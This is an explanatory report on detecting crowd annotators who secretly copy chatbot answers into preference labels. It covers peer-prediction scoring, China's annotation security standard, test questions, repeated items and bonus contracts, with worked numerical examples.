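value of the effort saved > chance of being caught × value of the remaining work

Suppose using a chatbot saves an annotator effort worth $20 a day, with a 1% daily chance of being caught. If the project will last another 100 days and is worth $100 a day more than the annotator's next best option, the expected loss from a day of cheating is 0.01 × $10,000 = $100, which exceeds the $20 gain. If the project will probably end in three days, the expected loss is only $3. Even then, people in urgent need of money may fear losing three days' pay, and many annotators would follow the rules anyway.

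Monitoring makes annotators who use AI without permission more likely to be caught, but it can also produce misleading evidence. One screenwriter switched off Mercor's tracking software to appear faster, and a reviewer who treats fast work as a sign of AI use could wrongly suspect them.

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers, some of whom recommended fair pay, meaningful tasks and realistic time limits to reduce AI use. These suggestions are plausible, but they come from experience and opinion, and the survey didn't test them.

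### The case for declared use

A complete ban also rules out help that could improve the labels, such as OpenAI's critic model or the AI assistants that annotators consulted for *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Veselovsky and colleagues warn against treating all use of language models as cheating, and ask whether spellchecked text counts as synthetic.

Of the 120 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues when AI use is acceptable, 61 described situations in which workers could use it for part of a task. The most common was polishing grammar, which 22 mentioned. Others included factual questions, checking an AI-written draft and helping people who work in a second language. Only 14 said AI use is never acceptable. One of their arguments was that there is no reason to pay a person if a chatbot's answer is good enough.

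Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that projects allowing AI give examples of permitted and forbidden uses, and ask workers which tool they used, what they used it for, and how much they relied on it. Researchers can then compare answers made with different amounts of help. For preference labels, a developer could let annotators use AI to look up a fact or correct the wording of a comment, but forbid them to ask it which answer is better.

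Asking annotators whether they used AI depends on their honesty. In the 2023 experiment, only 11 of the 31 people who had most clearly used AI admitted doing so. Nobody in Xu and Malkin's three groups on Prolific did, although they were told that their answer wouldn't affect their pay. They might still have worried about their ratings on the platform. Contractors who could be dismissed for using AI have even less reason to be truthful, so their vendor can't expect honest declarations.

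A more reliable arrangement is to build the approved assistant into the labelling page, where the software can record each question and answer. Annotators who want help then have less reason to use another chatbot, and the developer can check whether their choices follow the assistant's advice. Annotators can still use other chatbots, though, and may avoid the official one if they think managers will hold its records against them.

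A ban is easier to defend when the developer wants to know what people themselves prefer. An annotator can use a chatbot to help check a medicine's dosage and still make their own judgement about the response. But if they ask it which of two condolence messages sounds more sincere, its answer replaces the judgement the developer is paying for.

### China's standard for annotation work

Most of the rules described so far come from private contracts, but China has published a national standard. In April 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the national standards body issued *生成式人工智能数据标注安全规范* (*Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification*), which sets security requirements for labelling data for generative AI. It took effect that November. A standards retailer's site lists it as "recommended", so its requirements aren't automatically binding.

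The standard explicitly covers preference data, which it defines as scores or rankings that annotators give to different answers to the same prompt. It divides the work among four roles:

- Annotators label the data.
- Reviewers check the quality and safety of the labels.
- Arbitrators make the final decision when annotators disagree, and keep a record of it.
- Supervisors carry out spot checks on the people in the other roles.

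Everyone must complete training and pass an exam before starting work. The exam covers the labelling rules, the software, data security, the relevant laws and how to recognise risky content. Organisers must repeat the training and exam periodically or after a major change to the rules, and suspend or remove anyone who fails.

Under the final version of China's annotation specifications, nobody should both label and review the same task. The draft, SAMR's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2024), was stricter and barred people from holding any two roles in one task. For manual checks of finished work, the final version calls for randomly selected people who didn't work on that batch. Software may check the labels first, but people must then check a random sample of its results.

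Organisers must inspect a sample of every batch of ordinary data by hand and discard the batch if they find illegal or harmful content. For data that teaches a model to answer safely, a reviewer must approve every item, and the organiser must discard the batch if more than 5% of the items fail the safety check. When someone corrects a label, the record must show both versions, who made them and when.

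"Safety" here includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University that published a translation of the draft. A reviewer who follows the standard therefore checks political content as well as accuracy. In the standard's example of an ordinary preference pair, a user who plans to visit Beijing asks for an introduction to the city, and the rejected answer recommends going to Nanjing instead.

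CECC, an industry association, has since drafted more detailed guidance that builds on the standard. Its *面向人工智能的数据标注合规指南* (2025) covers the work from data collection to deletion, and is also meant for customers and outside assessors who inspect the work. Such inspections need openness that is rare in the industry. The Dutch research organisation SOMO reports that in 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used to develop their AI models.

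The Chinese standard does little about secret AI use. It allows organisers to use generative AI tools for labelling if the tools comply with Chinese law, but it neither forbids annotators to consult a chatbot nor requires them to declare it. The logs it requires must record what people do on the labelling platform, which wouldn't include a chatbot conversation on their phones. Separate reviewers provide a second opinion only if they don't ask the same chatbot. Arbitrators step in when people disagree, so a case would never reach them if two annotators copied the same wrong answer.

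## Scoring annotators when no correct answers are known

One choice between two answers reveals almost nothing about the annotator who made it, but an annotator may make hundreds of choices, and colleagues label many of the same items. Peer prediction methods score annotators by how their labels relate to other people's, without needing correct answers. Researchers designed these methods to reward careful, honest reports, and in 2025 a group adapted the approach to look for annotators who copy from a chatbot.

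Ordinary peer prediction can reward copying, so it had to be adapted. The new version scores only the agreement that a chatbot could not have produced. It detected many simulated copiers, but it can also give an honest annotator a low score.

### From simple agreement to peer prediction

The simplest method scores annotators by how often they give the same label as another annotator. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls this output agreement. The method works badly when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose 5% of messages are toxic, and careful annotators judge each message correctly 90% of the time, independently of one another. Two careful annotators agree on 82% of messages, but someone who labels every message "not toxic" without reading it agrees with a careful annotator on 86%.

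Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in 2005, but the developer had to know in advance how annotators' judgements were related. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh removed this requirement for yes-or-no questions by having each person label several items. Two annotators earn a bonus when they agree on the same item, and pay a penalty when one person's label on an item matches the other's label on a different item. On average, the score is:

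score = P(agree on the same item) − P(agree on different items)

For two options, this score is the numerator of Cohen's kappa, which is observed agreement minus chance agreement. The person who always answers "not toxic" now scores 0.86 − 0.86 = 0, while a careful annotator scores 0.82 − 0.76 = 0.06.

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended the method to questions with more than two options. Their version, the correlated agreement mechanism, changes what counts as agreement. For each pair of labels i and j, the developer calculates:

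Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i) × P(j)

P(i, j) is how often two annotators give labels i and j to the same item, and P(i) × P(j) is how often they would do so if their labels were unrelated. If P(i, j) is greater than P(i) × P(j), the pair counts as agreement, even if the labels differ. On a five-point preference scale, "A is slightly better" and "A is much better" would probably count as agreement.

Exact matching encourages graders to merge neighbouring grades. If one grader often gives a 1 where another gives a 2, both can raise their scores by reporting 1 whenever they think an item deserves either grade. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students on online courses had given one another. Exact matching avoided this problem on about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and on none with more.

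They also proved that no strategy scores higher on average than honest reporting, as long as annotators have only one source of information about each item. Honest annotators' average score is the sum of all the positive differences in the table of Δ values. Annotators who ignore the items average zero, because each row and column of the table adds up to zero.

### Why a cheap source of answers defeats it

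Annotators usually have more than one source of information. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, give an example in which students grade essays. Half of the essays are good, half are well written and half are long. A student who reads an essay carefully judges its quality correctly 70% of the time. Judging the writing is easier, and students get it right 90% of the time. They always judge the length correctly.

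These figures give the following scores when two students use the same approach:

| What both students judge | Agreement on the same essay | Agreement on different essays | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |
| Writing | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| Length | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Students who read the essays score about a sixth as high as those who check only the length. Annotators who compare chatbot answers could also score higher by always choosing the longer one.

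Experts may have a reason to hide what they know. Kong and Schoenebeck ask which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. Someone who knows this might still answer Florida to match a colleague.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that no scoring method can guarantee that careful, honest work earns the highest score if the method uses only annotators' reports and no prior knowledge of how their judgements are distributed. A developer who sees only the labels can't tell whether annotators agree because they all judged quality or because they all judged length. Judging length takes less effort, and it earns the same score if it produces the same pattern of labels.

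People sometimes exploit peer-prediction schemes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which workers on Mechanical Turk received a private signal with two possible values and reported it. Workers whose pay depended on peer prediction reported it truthfully less often than those with no such incentive. The researchers had shown them the possible earnings, which may have helped them coordinate. Gao and colleagues note that participants in several other experiments reported truthfully.

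A developer can avoid some of these incentives by using the scores only for auditing, not to set pay. But annotators may use a chatbot just to save effort, and those who ask the same one will still agree with each other.

### Removing the agreement a chatbot can explain

Kong and Schoenebeck suggested asking careful graders for their own opinion and for a prediction of what a careless grader would say. The developer can then reward only the information that the careless answer doesn't contain. When the careless answer would come from a chatbot, the developer can ask the chatbot directly instead of asking graders to predict it.

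This is the approach of Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. Their conditioned version of correlated agreement works as follows:

1. The developer has a language model label the items, or a sample of them.
2. It groups the items by the model's label, so all the items the model labelled A are together.
3. Within each group, it estimates how often two annotators give each pair of labels to the same item. This is the conditional joint distribution.
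4. It subtracts how often each pair would occur if the annotators' labels were unrelated within that group. If the result is positive, the pair counts as agreement.
5. For each item an annotator has labelled, the developer picks a random colleague who labelled it too, and adds 1 if their labels agree.
6. It then picks another item from the same group that the colleague labelled, and subtracts 1 if the colleague's label there agrees with the annotator's label on the original item.
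7. It averages the results within each group and combines the groups according to their size.

In symbols, step 4 calculates:

Δ(h, l, k) = P(h, l | k) − P(h | k) × P(l | k)

Here h and l are the two annotators' labels and k is the model's. The scoring rule depends only on whether Δ is positive.

Suppose a model chooses A on half of the comparisons and B on the other half. Where it chooses A, each honest annotator chooses A 70% of the time. Two honest annotators both choose A 55% of the time, both choose B 15% of the time, and disagree 30% of the time. Where the model chooses B, the figures are the same with A and B swapped.

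Without grouping, two honest annotators agree on 70% of items. Each chooses A half the time overall, so their labels on different items match 50% of the time, and an honest annotator scores 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. An annotator who copies the model also agrees with an honest annotator on 70% of items and chooses A half the time, so the copier's score is the same. Two copiers compared with each other would score 0.50.

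With grouping, the items the model labelled A are scored separately. Two honest annotators still agree on 70% of them. On different items in this group, they both choose A 49% of the time and both choose B 9% of the time, so the penalty is 0.58 and the score is 0.70 − 0.58 = 0.12. The copier chooses A on every item in the group. An honest colleague chooses A 70% of the time, whether on the same item or a different one, so the copier scores 0.70 − 0.70 = 0.

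The remaining 0.12 comes from what honest annotators notice that the model's choices don't reflect. When one honest annotator rejects the model's choice on an item, another is more likely to reject it too, while an annotator who copies the model never does.

### What the method guarantees

The proofs assume that the items are similar enough to treat as random draws from one pool, and that annotators are interchangeable. They also assume that the correct answer is the only thing linking honest annotators' labels to the chatbot's. That last assumption is doubtful for preferences, since people and models may both favor long answers.

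To state their main condition, Zhang and colleagues measure the agreement left after grouping:

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ P(z) Σ |P(x, y | z) − P(x | z) × P(y | z)|

X and Y are two annotators' labels, and Z is the label from the developer's model. The formula adds the sizes of both positive and negative differences, so it gives 0.24 for the honest pair in the example, twice their score of 0.12.

The guarantee for simple copying requires that two honest annotators share more of this remaining agreement than two copiers do, or than a copier and an honest annotator do. Honest work then scores higher on average than copying, guessing, or doing either on some of the items. In the example, an annotator who copies on a random half of the items and judges the rest honestly would score 0.06 against honest colleagues.

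Annotators can also judge an item themselves, ask a chatbot and combine the two answers. The guarantee against such mixed strategies is weaker. It limits how much annotators can gain, but only if the developer's labels remove almost all of the connection between the chatbot's answers and the correct ones, and between different copiers' answers. With n possible labels, the limit is:

(ε + ε₁ + ε₂)n² + (ε₁ + ε₂)n³

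ε₁ and ε₂ measure how strongly each annotator's chatbot labels are still connected to the correct answers after grouping, and ε measures the remaining connection between the two sets of chatbot labels. If all three are just 0.01 and there are two options, the limit is 0.28. The honest pair's remaining agreement is only 0.24, so in this case the guarantee is useless.

Annotators can also score higher by combining their own judgement with a chatbot's answer than by reporting honestly. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which annotators report one label only if both their own judgement and the chatbot's answer support it. The chatbot in effect helps them predict which of their judgements a colleague will share. With one choice of numbers, honest reporting scores 0.28 and the combined answers score 0.32. The researchers consider such strategies complex and impractical, but an annotator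 who consults a chatbot and sometimes overrules it could produce something similar without trying to cheat.

### Tests with simulated copiers

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of human labels. One had 3,459 social media comments that five Mechanical Turk workers had each marked as hateful, offensive or toxic. The other was MultiPref, the preference dataset from the Allen Institute's routing study, with four annotators per comparison and about 180 comparisons per annotator. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small versions of Gemma, Mistral and Phi.

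Each model labelled everything three times, so the researchers could use separate runs for two copiers and the developer. Grouping reduced the copiers' agreement but didn't eliminate it, even when all three runs came from the same model. The strict conditions for the guarantee against mixed strategies were therefore not met. The condition for simple copying held in nearly every comparison when the developer and at least one copier used the same model. The exception was GPT-4 on preference data, where the remaining agreement was 0.256 between two GPT-4 runs and 0.225 between two people.

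Nobody knew which original annotators had cheated, so the researchers treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% of the crowd copied a model, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common label. The researchers then checked how well several scores separated the original annotators from the cheaters.

The table shows AUC for the preference data, the probability that a randomly chosen original annotator scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm is an older method that alternates between guessing the correct answers from the labels and estimating each annotator's reliability from those guesses.

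| Model the cheaters copied | Output agreement | Correlated agreement | EM algorithm | Conditioned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The new method did much better than the others only when the cheaters copied GPT-4. For the other four models, the EM algorithm did as well or better, probably because these weaker models disagreed with people often enough for their copiers to stand out. GPT-4's labels were harder to spot because, before grouping, they were more closely related to people's labels than two experts' labels were to each other.

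The conditioned method was also more reliable across different mixtures of cheaters. When the cheaters copied GPT-4, its AUC fell to 0.77 or below in the worst tenth of the simulated crowds. The other methods fell to between 0.40 and 0.45, so they tended to rank cheaters above honest annotators. But on the social media comments, the conditioned method's average lead over ordinary correlated agreement was only 0.01 to 0.02 when the cheaters copied GPT-4.

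The largest improvement came in the one case where the condition for the guarantee failed, probably because at most a fifth of the crowd copied GPT-4, so the method mostly compared copiers with honest people. The result is encouraging, but the theory gives no reason to expect it in a crowd with more copiers.

Developers may not need model labels for every item. With model labels for half the items, the method beat ordinary correlated agreement in nearly all the tests, and labels for 20% were sometimes enough.

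Zhang and colleagues also tried a version for written answers, which could be useful when annotators have to justify their choices. It uses a model to turn each text into a list of judgements, removes what the list has in common with a chatbot's version, and compares what remains. In a test on reviews of 500 conference papers, it separated people from simulated cheaters better than comparing the texts directly did. They describe the method as a preliminary step.

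### When copiers use another model or outnumber everyone else

In the worked example, copiers used the developer's model and got exactly the same answers. Suppose they use a different chatbot instead. On items where the developer's model chooses A, this chatbot chooses A 80% of the time, and the chatbot and an honest annotator both choose A on 60% of those items. A copier then scores 0.08 when compared with an honest annotator and 0.32 when compared with another copier.

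An annotator's average score now depends on how many colleagues are copying:

| Share of colleagues copying | Honest annotator, copiers use the developer's model | Copier using the developer's model | Honest annotator, copiers use another model | Copier using another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 60% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Honest annotators always score higher than copiers who use the developer's model, though the gap shrinks as more annotators copy. But if copiers all use the other chatbot, they outscore honest annotators once about one colleague in seven is copying, and a developer who trusted the scores would remove honest annotators instead of copiers.

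Zhang and colleagues suggest getting labels from several models that annotators are likely to copy, scoring each annotator separately against each model's labels, and keeping the lowest score. An honest annotator should score reasonably well every time, while a copier should score badly against the model they copied. This worked in a test where the copiers chose at random between two models and the developer had labels from both. The method offers little protection against a model the developer hasn't thought of, unless that model answers much like one the developer has tried.

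They also argue that copying is less of a problem if everyone uses a different model, because the copiers then agree less with one another and older methods can identify them as outliers. But models from different companies often choose the same wrong answers, which weakens this argument.

A majority of copiers can also mislead a developer who has to learn from the annotators' own labels which pairs count as agreement, because the developer may learn the pattern of the chatbot they copied. Zhang and colleagues prove that copiers can't gain from this if grouping leaves their labels completely unrelated to the correct answers and to one another, but their own tests show that some connection remains. They also never simulated a crowd in which more than 20% of annotators copied a model.

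### Honest annotators who agree with the model

Agreeing with the model doesn't by itself lead to a low score. Honest annotators in the worked example agree with it 70% of the time and still score 0.12, because they tend to disagree with it on the same items as their colleagues do.

Such disagreements become rarer as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose honest annotators choose A on 95% of the items the model labels A, and two of them both choose A on 92%. Their score falls to 0.94 − 0.905, or about 0.035. An honest annotator who happens to agree with the model on every item scores zero. No analysis of the labels alone can distinguish this annotator from one who copies the model, because their labels are identical.

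*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) suggests this may be a growing problem. On annotation tasks from published research, models agreed with human annotators about as closely as those annotators agreed with one another. The study also recruited 165 crowd workers, who consistently agreed less with the human annotators. A developer that ranked people by agreement alone could therefore place someone who copied a model above an honest crowd worker. The conditioned score might still separate the two, but only if people share judgements that the model lacks.

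An honest annotator with unusual preferences can also score close to zero. If they reject the model's choice for reasons their colleagues don't share, their disagreements earn no bonus on average. Yet those labels may be among the most useful in the dataset for a developer who wants to learn about a range of tastes.

The opposite problem arises when people share a bias that the model doesn't. If annotators always choose the longer answer and the model's choices are unrelated to length, two of them agree on every item and score 0.50, more than four times the honest score in the example. Grouping by the model's label removes only the agreement that the label explains. A developer could also group the items by which answer is longer, but would first have to suspect that annotators were choosing by length.

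Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if models become much better than people at a task, whatever people still agree on after grouping may be shared mistakes, which the method would reward. This matters less when the developer wants to know what people like, since people's preferences are then the standard.

### Judging a dataset and judging a person

The scores are more useful for estimating the quality of a whole dataset. Suppose a group of annotators who worked under supervision averages 0.12, and a new batch of similar items from a large workforce averages 0.077. If a share c of the workforce copies the developer's model and everyone else is honest, the average should be:

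average score = 0.12 × (1 − c)²

The square appears because only comparisons between two honest annotators add to the score. Here c is about 20%. People who click at random also score zero on average, so the 20% could include them. The figure therefore better describes the share of annotators who add nothing to the model's labels than the share who used AI. A developer could use it to decide whether to pay for a batch, investigate it or collect the labels again.

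A single person's score is much noisier. For an annotator in the worked example with 180 items, the standard error is about 0.05 if the developer uses one penalty comparison for each item. Suppose 500 of 10,000 annotators copy the model, few enough to leave honest scores close to 0.12. The effect of different cut-offs would be roughly:

| Annotators flagged | Copiers flagged | Honest annotators flagged |
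|---|---|---|
| Those scoring below 0.06 | 450 | 1,000 |
| Those scoring below 0 | 250 | 55 |

The stricter cut-off misses half of the copiers, and about one in five or six of the people it flags is honest. Averaging over more penalty comparisons, as Shnayder and colleagues suggest, or collecting more labels per person would reduce the noise. Neither would help honest annotators whose true scores are close to zero because their tastes are unusual or the model agrees with them.

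Real scores are also likely to overlap more than this. In the test with GPT-4 copiers on preference data, an AUC of 0.85 means a cheater outscored an original annotator in about 15% of random pairings. Zhang and colleagues point out that some original annotators scored below the average cheater. These annotators may also have been cheating, or their items may have been unusually difficult.

A low score therefore justifies a closer look at someone's work, but not dismissing them or withholding their pay. Reviewers also need evidence from outside the labels, which can itself mislead. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 30.7% of participants copied or pasted something at least once, so copying or pasting alone proved little. Xu and Malkin warn that even their stricter test, which looks for people who both copied survey text and pasted outside text, could flag someone who was looking up an unfamiliar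 term and miss someone with a chatbot built into their browser.

Some researchers already penalise people on weaker evidence than a peer prediction score. Of the 44 who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had noticed AI-written answers, 17 had blocked workers. Most of the 44 relied on impressions. A peer prediction score is more systematic, but an annotator can't easily challenge it, because it depends on what colleagues chose and which model the developer used. Before acting on a low score, a developer could at least recalculate it using different colleagues' answers and several models, show the annotator the items that lowered it most, and ask them to explain their choices.

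## Test questions, repeated items and bonuses as checks on annotators

Peer prediction compares annotators with their colleagues, but vendors more often check each person's work on its own. They mix in test questions with known answers, show someone the same comparison twice, or pay a bonus for passing either kind of check. These checks are fairly good at catching people who click without reading, but much worse at catching people who use an AI system that can pass them.

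### How many test questions it takes

A test question looks like ordinary work, but the developer already knows the answer. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), an image-labelling project, gave each task a 10% chance of being a test question and blocked annotators for wrong answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected preference data, made 9.4% of its training tasks attention tests, or about one of the ten that each annotator did. The project let a whole queue of work move on to the main phase once annotators had passed at least 85% of the queue's tests, and it removed more than 350 people who failed several quality or performance checks.

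A few test questions provide little evidence about one annotator. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) excluded an annotator who passed two checks out of three, because the pass mark was 80%. Someone who passes 90% of such checks would still fail at least one of three 27% of the time.

Suppose a developer wants to tell an annotator who is right 75% of the time from one who is right 65% of the time. It accepts a 5% chance of flagging the better annotator (a false alarm) and wants an 80% chance of flagging the worse one (the test's power). The number of questions it needs is roughly:

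n = ((1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))²

Under a normal approximation, it takes about 125 test questions to tell an annotator whose true accuracy is 75% from one whose true accuracy is 65%. The check flags anyone who gets 85 or fewer right, which would include about 5% of the 75% annotators and 80% of the 65% annotators. Telling 75% from 70% with the same error rates would take about 480 questions.

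If 200 annotators each label 1,000 comparisons at $2.50 a label, the labels cost $500,000. Giving everyone 125 test questions adds 25,000 labels and $62,500, before the cost of writing the questions. A vendor that tests annotators every week has to pay for the questions every week. If 20 of the annotators are 65% accurate and the rest 75%, the test will flag about 16 of the 20 and 9 of the other 180, so more than a third of the people it flags are doing acceptable work.

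### Choosing the questions

Very easy test questions reveal little difference between annotators. *Play Favorites* used deliberately bad answers as checks, and annotators in the final dataset passed more than 97% of them, though the project had already removed people who repeatedly failed. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, one annotator passed the attention checks, which showed that this person was reading, but barely agreed with the others about whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively (an average kappa of 0.13).

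Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a good test question must have an answer that is certain and should look like the rest of the work. They use a reward model to estimate the probability that people would prefer one response to the other, and select the questions with probabilities furthest from 50%. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model's predictions for the 10% of comparisons with the most extreme probabilities matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time. They suggest using a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred, because annotators can learn to recognise a small set.

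One study asked 90 people on Prolific to pick the safer of two answers in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were test questions, and people who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base pay. For half of the participants, the test questions also contained an instruction such as "please select Response 2", and following it sometimes meant choosing the less safe answer.

People who passed the ordinary-looking questions were right on 92.2% of the other comparisons, and people who failed them were right on 81.1%. With the instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The ordinary-looking questions therefore separated good annotators from bad ones slightly better, but the gap was only about four points wider, which could easily be chance among so few people. The other seven comparisons had fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show that either kind of question predicts how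 people handle close comparisons.

### Experts and repeated items

Close comparisons are the main difficulty because they have no correct answer to test against. A developer can have an expert label some of the same items and count how often the annotator agrees. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much this reveals about the annotator and compares it with showing the annotator the same item twice.

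In their model, an annotator considers a comparison carefully with probability η (the Greek letter eta) and otherwise picks an answer at random. A careful annotator chooses A as often as people in general do. Experts have preferences of their own, so even a perfectly careful annotator will sometimes disagree with one. The chance that they agree is:

P(agree with the expert) = (1 + cη) / 2

The number c is the average of 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½), where p is the share of people who prefer answer A and p_e is the chance that the expert prefers A. If both are 0.9, c is 0.64. If both are 0.6, c is only 0.04, and the annotator's care hardly affects the result.

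For repeated items, the formula becomes:

P(same label twice) = (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

Here δ (delta) allows for careful annotators who change their minds, which they do with probability δ/2. Other people's preferences no longer matter, because each annotator is compared only with themselves.

The table compares an annotator who is always careful with one who is careful 80% of the time, using these formulas. The last column gives the number of checks needed to tell them apart, again with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power.

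| Check | Always careful | Careful 80% of the time | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, where p and p_e are 0.9 | 82.0% agree | 75.6% agree | About 240 |
| Expert, where p and p_e are 0.6 | 52.0% agree | 51.6% agree | Nearly 100,000 |
| Repeated items, where careful people repeat 99% of their choices | 99.0% agree | 89.2% agree | About 27 |
| Repeated items, where careful people repeat 68% of their choices | 68.0% agree | 64.4% agree | About 1,060 |

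Liu, Wang and colleagues also calculated how many labels an expert would need to inspect in the best case, where the expert can use any method and knows what share of people prefer each answer. On three of their four preference datasets, the expert would still need to inspect between 100 and 500 labels per annotator. On the fourth, where most comparisons were clear, far fewer would be enough. They point out that a company with enough experts to inspect a few hundred of each annotator's 1,000 weekly labels could have the experts do the labelling instead.

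Repeated items did better than the ideal expert over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on the dataset with the closest comparisons. This result was calculated from assumed values of δ, which the researchers argue should be small because careful people know what they like. But in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten people who repeated comparisons after three days made the same choice only 68% of the time. If they were all careful, δ was 0.64, and the method needs about 40 times as many repeats as it does when careful people make the same choice 99% of the time. People would look more consistent if they repeated items after an hour, but partly because they would remember what they clicked.

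The model also assumes that careless people choose at random, so it would rate someone who always picks the longer answer as perfectly careful. Ghafouri and colleagues raise a similar problem with honest annotators, who may be very consistent while measuring the wrong thing if, for example, they take "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "emotionally supportive". They suggest asking annotators how they interpret the criteria, or comparing how different groups apply them, since repeating items alone won't reveal the misunderstanding.

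### What a bonus can achieve

A developer that checks annotators' work can tie their pay to the results. Liu, Wang and colleagues analyse this with a principal-agent model, which economists use when one party pays another for effort it can't observe. The developer announces how it will pay, and the annotator then decides how careful to be by weighing the expected pay against the effort.

They compare two schemes. In a binary contract, the annotator gets a base wage and earns a fixed bonus for passing enough checks. In a linear contract, pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed. The benchmark is what the company could achieve if it saw the annotator's care directly. As the number of checks n grows, the company's shortfall from this benchmark shrinks in proportion to:

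- 1 / √(I × n × log n) for the fixed bonus
- 1 / (I × n) for steadily rising pay

Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall to about 44% of its earlier size with the bonus and to 25% with rising pay. The researchers also prove that no other contract shrinks it at a faster rate than rising pay. These results describe how fast the shortfall shrinks, not how large it is, so they don't rule out a bonus working better when there are few checks.

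The bonus improves slowly because annotators respond to it. If careful annotators are almost certain to pass, they can take less care and still expect the money, until they are close enough to the pass mark that bad luck could make them fail. Most people dislike uncertain pay, so the company has to offer more to make up for that risk. If annotators cared only about their average pay, rising pay would reach the benchmark with any number of checks, but few people with insecure work and rent to pay are likely to be indifferent to risk.

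The economists Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii had earlier found that bonuses were the better scheme, but they assumed that workers choose from a fixed list of effort levels. Annotators can be very slightly less careful, which makes the pass mark so easy to approach. Liu, Cai and colleagues still see an advantage in the bonus, because a company can set the pass mark to keep care close to a chosen level, whereas rising pay gives it less direct control.

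The term I, known as Fisher information, measures how much one check reveals about care:

I = c² / (1 − c²η²)

For repeated items, c is 1 − δ. If η is 0.8, one check on people who repeat 99% of their careful choices is worth about 18 checks on people who repeat 68%.

A poor check also makes pay depend more on luck. Suppose being careful on one more item in every hundred takes an annotator $1 worth of effort. If careful people repeat 99% of their choices, the company must pay about $2 for each percentage point of agreement to make that effort worthwhile. With 100 repeated items, luck alone would typically move someone's pay by about $6. If careful people repeat only 68%, the company must pay about $5.60 a point, and luck would move pay by about $27.

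The researchers checked their formulas with simulations, not with annotators working under the contracts. A real bonus for consistency might also encourage annotators to write down their answers or follow a simple rule they can repeat.

### When the assistant takes the test

An AI assistant can raise an annotator's test score without improving the annotator's judgement. Suppose an annotator working alone is right 75% of the time, and an assistant is right on 90% of the test questions. If the annotator accepts the assistant's answer on 80% of items and judges the rest alone, they will score 87%, and the test will largely measure the assistant's accuracy. Using a reward model to choose the questions could make this worse, because the questions one model is most confident about are probably easy for other models too.

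Simple attention checks do not reliably detect AI use. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) cites survey experiments in which recent language models passed them almost perfectly. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026), Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues had nine AI agents complete a survey. No single check reliably caught all nine, but written answers were the best way to tell them from people.

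The most informative test questions are the ones that the assistant gets wrong. A developer can learn more about over-reliance from ten of these than from 125 ordinary questions. Suppose people working alone answer such questions correctly 60% of the time. Someone who follows the assistant on 80% of items will get only 12% of these questions right. If a developer asked ten of them and flagged anyone who got two or fewer right, that would catch about 89% of people who rely on the assistant this much, and only about 1% of people who work alone.

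These questions are hard to find, however. The developer must either have trusted people work out where the assistant is wrong or plant errors that the assistant misses, as OpenAI did with its inserted bugs. It must also avoid questions that mislead both people and models. If only 20% of unaided people get them right, the same cut-off would flag two thirds of unaided people. The questions also go out of date when the assistant improves. They may miss somebody who secretly uses a different chatbot, though models share enough mistakes that some questions would still work.

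Repeated items are even easier to pass with AI. An annotator who copies a chatbot that gives the same verdict both times looks more careful than an honest person who changes their mind, and a bonus for consistency would pay the copier more. Swapping the order of the two answers the second time would expose the copier only if the chatbot's choice depends on the order.

### A sample labelled without the assistant

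A developer can measure an approved assistant's influence by withholding it from a random share of the items. If annotators chose when to use it, they would ask for help mainly with the difficult comparisons, and the items labeled with and without it wouldn't be comparable.

Suppose annotators label 10,000 comparisons, 1,000 of them without help. The assistant also judges those 1,000, but nobody sees its verdicts. If annotators agree with the assistant 70% of the time when its verdict is hidden and 88% when they see it, showing the verdict has changed about 18% of the choices in the assistant's favour. The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points if the labels are independent, and somewhat larger if a few people produced many of them. The developer can make the same comparison for any feature it worries about, such as how often people choose the longer answer.

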